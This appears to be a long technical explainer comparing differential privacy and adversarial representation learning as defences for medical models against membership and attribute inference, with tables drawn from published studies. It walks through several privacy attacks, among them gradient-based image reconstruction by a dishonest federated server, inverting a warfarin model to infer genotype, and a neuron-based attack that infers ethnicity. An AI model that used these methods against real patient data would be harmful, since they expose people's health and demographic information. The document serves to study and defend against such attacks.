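In the 2026 experiment, patients aged 70 and over were the worst-served group in 20 of 25 combinations of collection and starting point at ε ≤ 1. For networks pretrained on photographs, strict privacy slightly narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups, from 0.066 to 0.062, but lowered the worst-served group's AUC by 0.177. Networks that started from random weights had the narrowest age gap because they performed close to chance for every age group. A hospital that checked only the gap could conclude that private training had made its network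 fairer, so it should also check the AUC of the worst-served group.

### Other ways to reduce the loss

**Train fewer weights.** DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains. The main network in the 2026 experiment has 49.5 million, so the noise vector is typically about 7,000 times as long as the noise on a single weight, while clipping keeps each patient's contribution to a fixed length. Training only the last layer, which has 3,845 parameters, reduces that factor to about 62. Low-rank adaptation is a compromise that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. It did better than training the whole network in 11 of 12 comparisons. For networks that started from Boston X-rays, it roughly halved the loss from strict privacy:

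| Collection | No privacy, all weights | ε ≤ 1, all weights | ε ≤ 1, low-rank adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vietnam | 0.943 | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| Stanford | 0.835 | 0.780 | 0.810 |

The overall size of the network mattered much less. Switching to a version with 27.8 million weights changed the AUC by 0.017 on average.

Training with differential privacy requires a replacement for batch normalisation, which mixes information between images. If one patient leaves a batch of 128, the gradients of the other 127 can all change. Clipping limits each gradient to a length of C, but a gradient can still reverse direction, a change of 2C. Including the missing patient's own gradient, the sum could therefore change by up to 255C, and noise designed to hide a change of C would be far too weak. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used group normalisation, which avoids this problem.

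Training on more patients reduces the noise needed for the same protection, because each patient enters fewer batches. With a batch size of 128, each image has a 0.08% chance of entering a given batch if the dataset has 153,502 images, but a 13% chance if it has 975. A larger dataset also allows larger batches, which leave less noise in the averaged gradient.

**Data augmentation is worth reconsidering.** Developers often flip and rotate training images to prevent overfitting, but on the Aachen X-rays this made private training worse. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes the gradients more variable, although few studies have tested this properly. It isn't always harmful, since Ziller and colleagues used a much larger set of scans and got their best private results with augmentation.

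In the 2023 study, private training took about ten times as long on average as ordinary training, which slows the search for good settings. Each setting tried on the same patients' data also uses some of the privacy budget, and Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the ε they report does not include this.

### Very large privacy budgets

Ziller and colleagues base their advice to use some differential privacy, even with a large ε, on experiments with three sets of medical images. They trained networks from scratch on 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, on 10,015 skin photographs, and on 131 CT scans in which the network had to outline the liver and any tumours. They graded the outlines with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true outlines overlap perfectly.

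| ε | Mixed scans, Matthews correlation | Skin photographs, Matthews correlation | Liver, Dice | Liver tumours, Dice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.156 | 0.428 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.688 | 0.375 | 0.747 | 0.030 |
| 20 (32 for mixed scans) | 0.700 | 0.428 | 0.791 | 0.056 |
| 10⁹ (10¹² for mixed scans) | 0.708 | 0.520 | 0.912 | 0.297 |
| No privacy | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.916 | 0.284 |

With the privacy budgets in the fourth row, the performance of the skin and liver networks was statistically indistinguishable from that of networks trained without differential privacy, and the network for mixed scans kept 99% of its score. But at ε = 8, the liver network found almost no tumours.

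The team then tried to reconstruct training images by acting as a dishonest server that coordinates training between hospitals. The server adds a layer at the front of the network and requests the update from one image at a time. In that layer, the gradient for each weight equals the gradient for a constant term multiplied by the value of one pixel. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the pixel's exact value, and repeating this for every pixel gives the whole image.

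Noise in the gradients makes the division inaccurate. The attack recovered nearly every image without differential privacy, but none with any of the budgets in the table. The protection can still fail if the budget is extremely large. At ε = 10¹⁵, the attack reconstructed 39% of the liver images with an error of 10% or less.

These budgets give only weak formal guarantees. At ε = 10⁹, the proven upper limit on reconstruction by a worst-case attacker is 100%, the same as without differential privacy, and there is no useful limit on membership inference. In the attack on the skin photographs at that budget, the noise on each weight was only 2% of the clipping length. An attacker who saw one update and already had the patient's image could almost certainly tell whether that image was in the batch.

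Smaller budgets formally limit the chance of reconstruction, but the limit is weak for small datasets. For the liver scans, the worst-case chance is 18% at ε = 8 and 74% at ε = 20, and even at these budgets the network was much less accurate than an ordinary one. Ziller and colleagues warn against choosing arbitrarily large budgets because a future attack could come closer to the theoretical limit. A hospital that uses ε = 10⁹ is relying on the failure of the attacks tried so far rather than on the mathematical guarantee.

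## Which defence better protects a patient's attributes?

Adversarial representation learning better protects a query patient's age, sex or ethnicity, because differential privacy doesn't limit what an encoder reveals about the records that pass through it. Differential privacy helps a training patient when an attacker tries to infer one missing value in the patient's record, but only against the extra risk of having been in the training data.

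### Nine methods on census records and faces

Zhao and colleagues compared the two defences directly. Five of their nine methods, including gradient reversal, are designed to hide a chosen attribute. Ordinary training and principal component analysis, which compresses data, are not. The remaining two methods are DP-SGD and *local differential privacy*, which adds random noise to each person's data before anyone else sees it.

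On US census data, the network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the attacker tried to infer the person's gender, age (over 35 or not) or education (college or not). On 23,705 photographs of faces, the network predicted gender and the attacker tried to infer age or ethnicity. The table shows the census results for age and education under three adversarial methods, all with λ set to 5.

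| | Attack accuracy, age | Income accuracy when hiding age | Attack accuracy, education | Income accuracy when hiding education |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 71.9% | 84.7% | 70.9% | 84.9% |
| Gradient reversal | 53.8% | 84.2% | 55.3% | 85.0% |
| Alternating updates | 55.7% | 84.5% | 54.6% | 84.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 54.0% | 78.0% | 53.9% | 80.9% |
| Always giving the more common answer | 54.6% | 75.2% | 54.6% | 75.2% |

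With gradient reversal, the attacker did about as well as someone who always gave the more common answer, and the network predicted income almost as accurately as before. Hiding age reduced accuracy so little partly because the undefended network already made many errors. About 12% of the younger people and 35% of the older ones had high incomes, so hiding age completely requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 0.23. The undefended network had an overall error of 15.3%, so its two rates already added up to at least 0.28.

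Zhao and colleagues tested DP-SGD at two noise levels on each dataset, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The privacy budgets were ε = 33.7 and 0.57 for the census data and 25.7 and 2.7 for the faces. They list gradient reversal and local differential privacy among the methods that hid attributes effectively, but not DP-SGD. Both forms of differential privacy could make the network much worse at its main task. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the noise was either large enough to remove the useful information along with the attribute, or too small to remove either.

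The size of this advantage may not carry over to medicine, since neither dataset is clinical. On Song and Shmatikov's health records, adversarial training hid almost nothing about age, so it could hardly have beaten any other method by much there. Zhao and colleagues also don't specify whether they trained a new attacker on each finished encoder. They refer to the best adversary their algorithm found, which could be the discriminator itself. Retrained attackers often recover much more than the discriminator does.

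The comparison also put DP-SGD at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy is not designed to hide attributes, and they did not measure how well any of the nine methods protected people in the training data.

### Why DP-SGD leaves the representation readable

Because DP-SGD puts its noise in the weights, every query patient's record goes through the same noisy encoder.

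Suppose an invented encoder takes two blood measurements, a and b. Without noise, it would pass them on unchanged. With noise, it outputs

z₁ = 0.8a + 0.3b and z₂ = −0.4a + 1.1b.

A patient with measurements (2, 1) gets the representation (1.9, 0.3), which looks quite different from the record. But an attacker who has the encoder can solve the two equations:

a = 1.1 × 1.9 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 2 and b = 0.4 × 1.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.

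The attacker recovers the record exactly, including anything the measurements reveal about the patient's sex. A real encoder discards some information and is harder to reverse, but the attacker can instead train a classifier to predict sex directly from its outputs. The noise doesn't prevent this because it affects every patient's record in the same way.

If a hospital skipped training and filled this encoder with random weights, no patient's record would have influenced them, so the encoder would satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0, the strongest possible guarantee. But for almost any random choice of weights, an attacker who had them could still solve the equations.

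Local differential privacy does protect query patients, because the noise goes into each record. It requires that any two records produce a given noisy output with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^ε. From this it follows that an attacker's inference advantage for any attribute is at most

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

With ε = 1, an attacker who sees a patient's noisy record can guess the patient's sex correctly at most 73% of the time if men and women are equally common. But the same limit applies to diagnosis, so if half the patients are ill, no network using the noisy records can diagnose more than 73% of patients correctly. With ε = 4, both limits rise to 98%, so sex has almost no guaranteed protection.

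Real performance would usually be well below these limits, because the noise has to mask a change in every measurement at once. A discriminator can penalise information about sex while the task loss rewards information about the disease. Noise added without distinguishing between the two can't selectively remove information about sex, which explains the pattern Zhao and colleagues found.

### Inferring a gene from a warfarin dose

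Inferring a missing value for a patient in the training data is a fairer test of differential privacy. One study ran this test on a model for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and too little can lead to a stroke while too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, account for about 54% of the variation in dose.

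Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, trained a linear regression on 2,644 patients to predict the dose from genes, demographic details and medical history. They then tried to run it backwards. Their attacker has the model, a patient's actual dose and some of the patient's other details, and knows how common each value is and how large the model's errors usually are. The attack has four steps:

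1. The attacker lists every complete record that fits the known details, including every possible genotype.
2. The attacker runs each record through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. The attacker weights each record by how common its values are and by how likely the patient's actual dose would be, given the predicted one.
4. The attacker adds up the weights for each genotype and picks the genotype with the highest total.

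For VKORC1, which has three possible genotypes in the data, the attack was right for up to 58% of training patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. The attack came within about five percentage points of a model trained specifically to predict this genotype. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the specially trained model did better than always guessing the most common genotype.

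Fredrikson and colleagues then made the regression differentially private by adding noise to the function it minimises in training, a different method from DP-SGD. At ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only five points better than guessing. At ε = 20, it worked almost as well as without differential privacy. A second method, which releases a noisy synthetic copy of the dataset, leaked more about VKORC1 at every value of ε tested.

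To see how this protection would affect patients, the team simulated a clinical trial with patients drawn from 853 whose data had not been used for training. Each simulated patient started on a fixed dose of 10 milligrams a day, a dose based on the ordinary regression, or a dose based on a private one. Over 90 days, the simulation adjusted the dose by standard rules according to simulated blood tests, and the team calculated each patient's risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

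At privacy budgets of ε = 5 or below, the private regression increased all three risks compared with the fixed dose, by a factor of up to 1.26. At ε = 20 and above, it seemed to reduce the risks of stroke and death, but it gave the genes little protection. The fixed dose reveals nothing about anyone's genes, so a hospital would have no reason to replace it with the strictly private model. The trade-off between privacy and patient risk may be less severe with newer methods or more patients.

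Adversarial training wouldn't solve this problem either. An encoder that ignored the gene would probably defeat the attack, because changing the genotype in the record would no longer change the predicted dose. But the model could then no longer adjust the dose to the patient's genes, which is its purpose.

### Is inference from population facts a privacy breach?

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied to such attacks in a 2016 blog post, which OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists alongside the warfarin study. He objected that they infer something about a person from a fact about the population. Some variants of VKORC1 lower the dose of warfarin that people need. Anyone who knows this and a person's dose can make a good guess at which variant the person has, even if the person never took part in a study. The only way to prevent the guess is to keep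 the medical finding secret.

The warfarin results largely support him. Fredrikson and colleagues found that the attack on the ordinary regression was about three points less accurate for patients outside the training data. The attack beat guessing by 22 points, so roughly 19 of those points would apply to anyone. The other three or so came from having been in the data, and they are the only ones differential privacy is designed to limit.

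At ε = 1, the difference between training patients and other patients disappeared, as it should. But the attack's total gain also fell from 22 points to five, because the noisy model had lost much of the link between the gene and the dose, which also made its doses worse for patients. A more accurate private method would restore that link and most of the attack's success.

McSherry's argument assumes that the attacker could have learned the population fact elsewhere. Jayaraman and Evans point out that this isn't always true. They cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode's view that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it makes guesses about a person more accurate, whether or not that person was in the training data. In their earlier comparison, most attacks did no better than imputation, but the attacker had plenty of data from the same population. Jayaraman and Evans also tested attackers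 with much less data.

The target was a network trained on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 training patients. About 28% of patients in the data were Hispanic, so a random pick of 100 would include about 28 Hispanic patients.

Jayaraman and Evans designed a new attack for someone with the network's full weights. It looks for individual units inside the network, called neurons, that respond to ethnicity:

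1. The attacker takes records of people whose ethnicity is known and changes every non-Hispanic entry to Hispanic.
2. The attacker runs all the records through the network and finds the ten neurons whose outputs best separate the people who really are Hispanic from those whose entries were changed.
3. The attacker enters "Hispanic" in each target patient's record, runs it through the network, and ranks the patients by a weighted average of the ten neurons' outputs.

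The table gives the number of correct answers among the attacker's 100 choices.

| Records the attacker already has | Imputation, no model | Best attack using predictions | Best attack using full weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

With 5,000 records, access to the network gave the attacker little advantage, since the three results differ by less than their uncertainty. With 50 records, imputation failed, but the attacker with the weights was right half the time, because the attacker could use what the network had learned about how ethnicity relates to the other columns.

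Jayaraman and Evans report that differentially private training did not remove this risk, because the attack relies on patterns in the population. Adversarial training does target this kind of information, but Song and Shmatikov found that an attribute hidden in the encoder's last layer remained readable in earlier layers, which an attacker with the full weights can inspect.

### The extra risk to training patients

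For VKORC1, the attacker's success on training patients and on everyone else differed by three points, a gap that Yeom and colleagues call the *attribute advantage*.

Any attack with an attribute advantage can also reveal membership. Suppose an attacker has someone's full record. The attacker can hide the genotype, run the attribute attack on the rest of the record, and answer "member" if the attack guesses the genotype correctly. The true-positive rate of this membership attack is the attribute attack's success rate on training patients, and its false-positive rate is the success rate on everyone else. The difference between them is the attribute advantage. Any limit on membership inference, including the one from differential privacy, therefore limits the attribute advantage too.

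The limit can be loose. Suppose an attack on a warfarin model with ε = 1 is right for 41% of people outside the training data. Being in the data can reduce a person's chance of a wrong guess by a factor of at most e, from 59% to about 22%, so the attack could be right for up to about 78% of training patients without violating the guarantee. However, Fredrikson and colleagues found no difference between the two groups at ε = 1.

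An attacker may be able to infer a patient's attribute even when the attribute advantage is small. Yeom and colleagues show that the advantage depends on overfitting and on how strongly the attribute influences the model's output. The extra risk to training patients is largest when that influence is moderate. If a gene hardly changes the predicted dose, the attacker can't tell one genotype from another. If it changes the dose a great deal, the attacker can infer the genotype of almost anyone, so training patients are no more exposed than other people.

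### Synthetic health records

Some hospitals would rather release synthetic records than a diagnostic model. In *Comprehensive evaluation framework for synthetic tabular data in health*, Hernandez, Osorio-Marulanda and colleagues (2025) tested whether differential privacy makes such records safer. They trained five kinds of generator on three health datasets, with and without differential privacy at ε = 1. Their attacker knows part of a patient's record, finds the most similar synthetic record, and copies the missing value from it.

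The table gives the attack's score without and then with differential privacy, where 0 is best. Bold type marks a statistically significant fall.

| Generator | Leukaemia (1,232 training records) | Stroke (31,169) | Cardiovascular disease (56,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonparametric copula | **0.398 → 0.274** | **0.231 → 0.196** | **0.175 → 0.070** |
| Gaussian copula | 0.036 → 0.018 | **0.026 → 0.017** | **0.028 → 0.013** |
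| Adversarial network (CTGAN) | 0.028 → 0.022 | 0.026 → 0.025 | 0.036 → 0.029 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.039 → 0.039 | 0.036 → 0.040 | 0.031 → 0.033 |
| Diffusion model | **0.064 → 0.044** | 0.027 → 0.039 | 0.032 → 0.041 |

Differential privacy significantly lowered the score in only six of the fifteen cases, but in most of the others the score was already low. Only the nonparametric copula, a statistical model that follows the original data closely, started with a high score, and differential privacy lowered it on all three datasets. On the leukaemia data, though, the copula's score with differential privacy was still more than four times that of any other generator without it.

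These scores should mostly reflect the extra risk to training patients, because Hernandez and colleagues used held-out patients as a control group. Low scores therefore don't rule out patterns in the synthetic records that an attacker could use against anyone. The significance tests also don't measure how much the results would change with a fresh draw of the privacy noise, because the team trained each generator only once per dataset and repeated only the evaluation.

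The loss of accuracy varied even more than the gain in privacy. Hernandez and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic records and compared their accuracy with that of classifiers trained on real records. On the cardiovascular data, the nonparametric copula's attack score fell by more than half, while the average accuracy gap stayed at about 5 percentage points. For the Gaussian copula, the attack score fell by only 0.015, and the accuracy gap grew from 9 points to 37.

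## Which defence better protects membership?

Differential privacy better protects patients in the training data from membership inference. It limits every membership attack, while adversarial representation learning penalises an encoder only for revealing a chosen attribute. The adversarial objective does not compare training patients with other people. Hiding an attribute such as age, sex or race might still reduce membership leakage if models memorise patients more easily when they can detect that attribute.

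### Does hiding attributes also hide membership?

Askari and Golnari tested this with three ready-made image encoders with frozen weights. They trained task heads on top of each encoder to detect conditions in chest X-rays from Stanford and, for two of the encoders, the NIH. For each combination of encoder and head, they trained the head 200 times, each time on a random half of 10,500 patients, and ran the likelihood-ratio attack.

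Each patient then had two scores: the AUC of the membership attack on that patient, and the probability that a linear classifier, given the representation, assigned to the patient's true sex, race or age group. If patients with easily recognised demographics were easier to detect as members, the two scores would be positively correlated.

Askari and Golnari found almost no correlation in the Stanford X-rays. They calculated 72 correlations, covering the three attributes, the three encoders, several kinds of head and repeated runs. After they adjusted for each patient's number of X-rays, number of findings, group size and how unusual the patient's representation was, no correlation was further from zero than 0.035.

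A correlation can fail to reach statistical significance because a study is too small, so the team used a stricter test. They counted a correlation as equivalent to zero only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay between −0.1 and 0.1 and the attribute score explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. All 72 correlations passed. On the NIH X-rays, 22 of 28 correlations met the first condition. The six exceptions were all negative correlations involving age and the largest heads, so patients whose age was easier to infer were slightly harder to detect.

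RAD-DINO, the encoder that revealed the most about demographics, also leaked the most about membership. With only three encoders, this could be chance, or a more detailed representation may help both kinds of attacker.

Askari and Golnari then used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from the representations of the Stanford X-rays, and trained new heads. The table shows AUCs before and after erasure for two encoders with the largest head. The last row gives the underdiagnosis gap, which is how much more often the network classified ill patients as healthy if they were under 40 than if they were in the largest age group.

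| | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on age, linear | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.872 → 0.511 |
| Attack on age, small neural network | 0.820 → 0.561 | 0.853 → 0.692 |
| Attack on race, small neural network | 0.683 → 0.591 | 0.804 → 0.666 |
| Attack on sex, small neural network | 0.914 → 0.794 | 0.998 → 0.994 |
| Membership attack | 0.698 → 0.700 | 0.907 → 0.913 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |

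Membership was as easy to detect after erasure as before. Erasure did make the networks fairer to younger patients, but it lowered task AUC by 0.01 to 0.02. With BiomedCLIP, however, patients aged 80 and over went from being underdiagnosed slightly less often than the largest group to slightly more often.

The result for sex on RAD-DINO is uninformative, because a small neural network could still identify almost everyone's sex after the erasure. Age on BiomedCLIP is a better test, because even the neural network could recover little about age after the erasure. The membership attack was no less successful there than before.

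This experiment differs considerably from adversarial representation learning, which changes the encoder itself. Askari and Golnari erased information from the output of finished encoders and measured what the heads leaked about their own training patients. A discriminator that acts throughout training could change how much an encoder memorises about the patients it was trained on, which their experiment could not detect.

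### What makes a model leak membership

The size of the head and the length of training mattered far more than demographics. The table gives results from one run with RAD-DINO on the Stanford X-rays. A "pass" means going through the training data once.

| Head | Task AUC | Attack AUC | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Patients with an attack AUC of at least 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
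| Linear, 30 passes | 0.779 | 0.694 | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 hidden units, 30 passes | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 64 hidden units, 30 passes | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 512 hidden units, 5 passes | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 512 hidden units, 30 passes | 0.770 | 0.907 | 12.6% | 59.3% |

The last head leaked so much because it was both large and trained for a long time. When it was trained for 5 passes instead of 30, or had 64 units instead of 512, the attack did no better than on a linear head. The extra 25 passes did not improve diagnosis, so their main effect was to make the head memorise its training patients. Its roughly 400,000 parameters, compared with 11,000 in the linear head, gave it the capacity to do so.

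These figures may be inflated because RAD-DINO's original training data included the Stanford X-rays. On the NIH X-rays, moving from a linear head to the largest one raised the attack AUC by less, from 0.69 to 0.81. Shorter training also lowered the task AUC there for one encoder, BiomedCLIP, from 0.76 after 30 passes to 0.74 after 5.

A hospital that builds on a frozen encoder can therefore remove much of the leakage, with almost no trade-off, by using a linear head. But 1.4% of patients still had an attack AUC of at least 0.9. DP-SGD could rule that out by enforcing a per-patient Gaussian limit of μ = 1.67, which corresponds to ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. No patient's AUC could then exceed 0.88, although an (ε, δ) guarantee with those values would not ensure this by itself.

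The exposed patients tended to be medically unusual, with more findings, rarer findings or few similar X-rays in the data, but these features left most of the variation in risk unexplained. Patients with many X-rays also had higher risk scores, mostly because of the scoring method. Askari and Golnari, like Knolle and colleagues, gave each patient the highest score among that patient's X-rays, and the highest of ten scores tends to exceed the highest of two even if every X-ray is equally risky. When Askari and Golnari used the average or picked one X-ray at random, the effect largely disappeared for all but one of the models.

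Research on fairness methods also suggests that no simple rule connects demographics to membership. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) applied five such methods, none adversarial, to tabular data on subjects such as credit, law-school admissions and US medical spending. The methods raised or lowered membership risk depending on the type of model and the size of the group. Smaller groups were usually more exposed. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a record's influence on its own prediction is inversely proportional to the size of its group. A patient in a group of 50 would then have ten times the influence of one in a group of 500.

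### The closest test of an adversarially trained network

There seems to be no published membership attack on a clinical encoder trained adversarially to hide age, sex or race. The closest experiment used photographs of faces in which one gender outnumbered the other nine to one. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise smiling in these photographs, then retrained the networks with several methods meant to make them fairer, including adversarial training.

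Tian and colleagues' main results are for a method that blends training examples from the two groups. It lowered the accuracy of a simple membership attack from 59.8% to 53.2% (guessing would be right half the time). It also reduced the share of members caught by the likelihood-ratio attack from 0.6% to 0.2%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They report that adversarial training reduced the simple attack's accuracy even more. They attribute the protection to the model's lower confidence on most of the training photographs, which narrows the gap between members and everyone else.

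However, the protection disappeared when the attacker could query both the original network and the fairer one. Retraining shifts predictions differently for members and non-members, and the attacker can look for that difference. The simple attack was then right 60.6% of the time, and the likelihood-ratio attack caught 1.2% of members, twice as many as on the original network alone. A hospital could create this situation by replacing a released ordinary network with one that hides patients' sex, because an attacker may have kept the old predictions.

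DP-SGD at ε = 0.85 protected membership against both attacks. Even with access to two networks, the simple attack was right only 53.4% of the time, and the likelihood-ratio attack did no better than guessing. Private training also made gender harder to infer from the representation, lowering an attacker's accuracy from 82.9% to 64.3%, although the differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover that attack. Gender was probably harder to infer because an encoder trained with so much noise learns less about faces in general, and Tian and colleagues found that smaller privacy budgets also made the networks worse at recognising smiles.

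### Adversarial training against a membership attacker

A developer can also aim adversarial training directly at membership. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, replaced the discriminator with an attack network that tries to distinguish training patients from *reference patients*, who come from the same population but whose records the diagnostic network does not learn to diagnose. Both networks train on one expression:

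min over diagnostic network, max over attack network, of L_task + λ · G,

where G = ½ · (average of ln h over training patients) + ½ · (average of ln(1 − h) over reference patients), and h is the probability the attack network gives that a patient is in the training data. G is highest when the attack network is confident and right. The training loop has three steps:

1. The software runs a batch of training patients and a batch of reference patients through the diagnostic network.
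2. The attack network receives each patient's predictions and true label, and its weights move in the direction that raises G. The software repeats the first two steps several times.
3. The software takes a fresh batch of training patients, and the diagnostic network's weights move in the direction that lowers L_task + λ · ln h, averaged over the batch.

Suppose λ is 2 and the diagnostic network gives a training patient's correct diagnosis a probability of 99%. Based on that confidence, the attack network estimates a 90% chance that the patient is a member. If the diagnostic network lowered this estimate to 50%, the second term would fall from −0.21 to −1.39. This outweighs the rise in diagnostic loss unless the probability of the correct diagnosis drops below about 31%. Training therefore pushes the network strongly towards being less certain about its training patients.

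Nasr and colleagues tested the method on records of hospital stays in Texas, shopping records and small photographs. The attacker knew a quarter to a half of the training records and tried to identify the others.

| Data | Task accuracy on new records | Gap between training and new records | Attack accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas hospital stays | 51.9% → 47.5% | 29.7 → 7.5 points | 63.0% → 51.0% |
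| Shopping records | 80.1% → 76.5% | 19.9 → 15.7 points | 67.6% → 51.6% |
| Photographs | 70.6% → 67.6% | 29.4 → 12.7 points | 54.5% → 51.0% |

On average, the attack did hardly better than guessing, and task accuracy fell by three to four percentage points. An ordinary penalty on large weights was less effective. On the shopping records, a mild penalty slightly improved task accuracy but left the attack's accuracy at 60%. A penalty strong enough to bring the attack's accuracy down to 50.6% also cut task accuracy to 32.1%.

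The method needs many reference patients. With 20,000 shopping records for training, the attack was right 59.2% of the time when the developers had 1,000 reference records and 51.6% when they had 20,000. A small hospital would have to hold back records it needs for training. The reference patients' records also influence the diagnostic network through the attack network, and nothing in the objective hides that these patients took part.

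Nasr and colleagues argue that an ideal solution to the objective guarantees privacy, because the network's predictions for training patients then have the same distribution as its predictions for everyone else. Real training may not find that solution. More importantly, the two distributions can be almost identical while one patient's membership is fully exposed. If a network memorises one unusual record among 10,000 and its predictions for the other 9,999 patients look like predictions for people outside the training data, the overall distribution barely changes. Learning to detect that one patient barely improves the attack network's performance, so adversarial training does little to stop the diagnostic network from memorising the record. The likelihood-ratio attack, which tests each record separately, can still detect that the patient was in the training data.

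### Five other defences and the most vulnerable records

Many later defences also had good average results but no proof of privacy. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, retested five of them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They left out Nasr and colleagues' method because researchers had already found ways around it.

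Aerni and colleagues first measured how much an attack's average success can understate the risk to individual photographs. Using 20,000 undefended networks, each trained on a random half of the photographs, they calculated the likelihood-ratio attack's success on each photograph. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected about 4% of members overall but detected the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time. The most exposed photographs had wrong labels or showed something odd, such as a boat on land.

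Few researchers can train 20,000 networks for every defence, so the team instead planted 500 *canaries*, records designed to be as easy to memorise as the most exposed real ones. For most defences, these were photographs with random wrong labels. The team trained 64 networks per defence, put each canary in the training data of half of them, and attacked each network using the other 63 as references. They also adapted the attack to the defence where necessary.

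The table shows the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, first by the standard attack on ordinary photographs and then by the adapted attack on canaries.

| Defence | How it works | Ordinary photographs | Canaries | Task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAMP | Discourages confident predictions, then replaces the confidence values with random ones in the same order | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
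| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss from falling too low | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | Teaches a final network with predictions from networks that had not seen the record | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | Trains the encoder without labels | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| DFKD | Teaches a final network with synthetic images | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | Clips gradients and adds a little noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
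| DP-SGD, ε above 100 million | The same, with less protection | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| No defence | | 13.4% | 100% | 94.1% |

DFKD looked like the safest of the five on ordinary photographs but was nearly the worst on canaries. At about 88% task accuracy, HAMP leaked ten times as much as DP-SGD, and the others leaked even more. Earlier comparisons favoured such defences partly because they ran DP-SGD with small privacy budgets and older training methods, which limited its task accuracy to 80% or less. Aerni and colleagues used newer training methods and chose DP-SGD's settings for accuracy.

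The adapted attacks exploited a weakness in each design. HAMP scrambles its confidence values but still reveals the network's top answer, so the attacker shifted and flipped each photograph and noted how often that answer was correct. SELENA protects a record when the attacker considers it alone, but a near-duplicate elsewhere in the training data can reveal it. That would be a serious problem for a hospital, because a patient's follow-up X-rays often look very similar.

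At budgets this large, the proven limit on membership inference is too loose to be useful, so the evidence for DP-SGD's advantage here is experimental, as it is for the other defences. Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack designed for DP-SGD that beats the standard one in this setting, but someone may find one. DP-SGD's protection also weakened when the team tuned it to raise accuracy by less than one point, to 91.8%. The attack then caught 63.2% of the canaries.

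The study did not use clinical data, and adversarial representation learning was not among the five defences it tested. It still shows that a low average attack score is poor evidence for any defence that lacks a privacy proof. The published evidence that adversarial training protects against membership inference consists mainly of such averages.

### Later results

A more recent comparison seems to favour simpler methods. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) trained a network on shopping records with a penalty on large weights and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. This lowered the attack AUC from 0.573 to 0.519 and barely changed task accuracy, which stayed at about 87%. DP-SGD at ε = 2.38 lowered the attack AUC to 0.504 but reduced task accuracy to 61%.

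This comparison has the faults that Aerni and colleagues describe, because it uses average scores, simple attacks and a version of DP-SGD with low accuracy. Khalil and colleagues themselves found that some records, mainly those unusual for their class, remain exposed in networks that don't overfit. Stopping training early also helped less than it did on chest X-rays, lowering the attack AUC slightly on the shopping records and making no real difference on CIFAR-10.

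Another approach adds noise only where it is needed. In *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2024), Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues used the likelihood-ratio attack to find vulnerable photographs in CIFAR-10, then trained with extra noise and different weights for those photographs. They report that this cut the privacy risk at least tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy. A hospital would have to run the attack before training its final network, and any patient the attack missed would not get the extra protection.

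The most direct evidence for medical models comes from Knolle and colleagues, who also trained networks with differential privacy. Stronger privacy settings made the attack less successful for every patient, including unusual patients whose risk tends to be hidden in averages. But fully protecting everyone required stronger settings than earlier work had suggested and a guarantee that covered all of a patient's records together.

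## Can the two be combined, and which suits which kind of release?

A hospital that needs to protect both training patients and query patients can combine the two defences. It can use DP-SGD to train the encoder, task head and discriminator together. Alternatively, it can train the encoder against a discriminator and add random noise to each representation before sending it out, which gives a formal guarantee to query patients but not to training patients.

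### Private training against a discriminator

With gradient reversal, the software computes one gradient per record, covering the weights of all three networks. It then clips that whole gradient to length C and adds noise to the sum of the batch's clipped gradients, as in ordinary DP-SGD.

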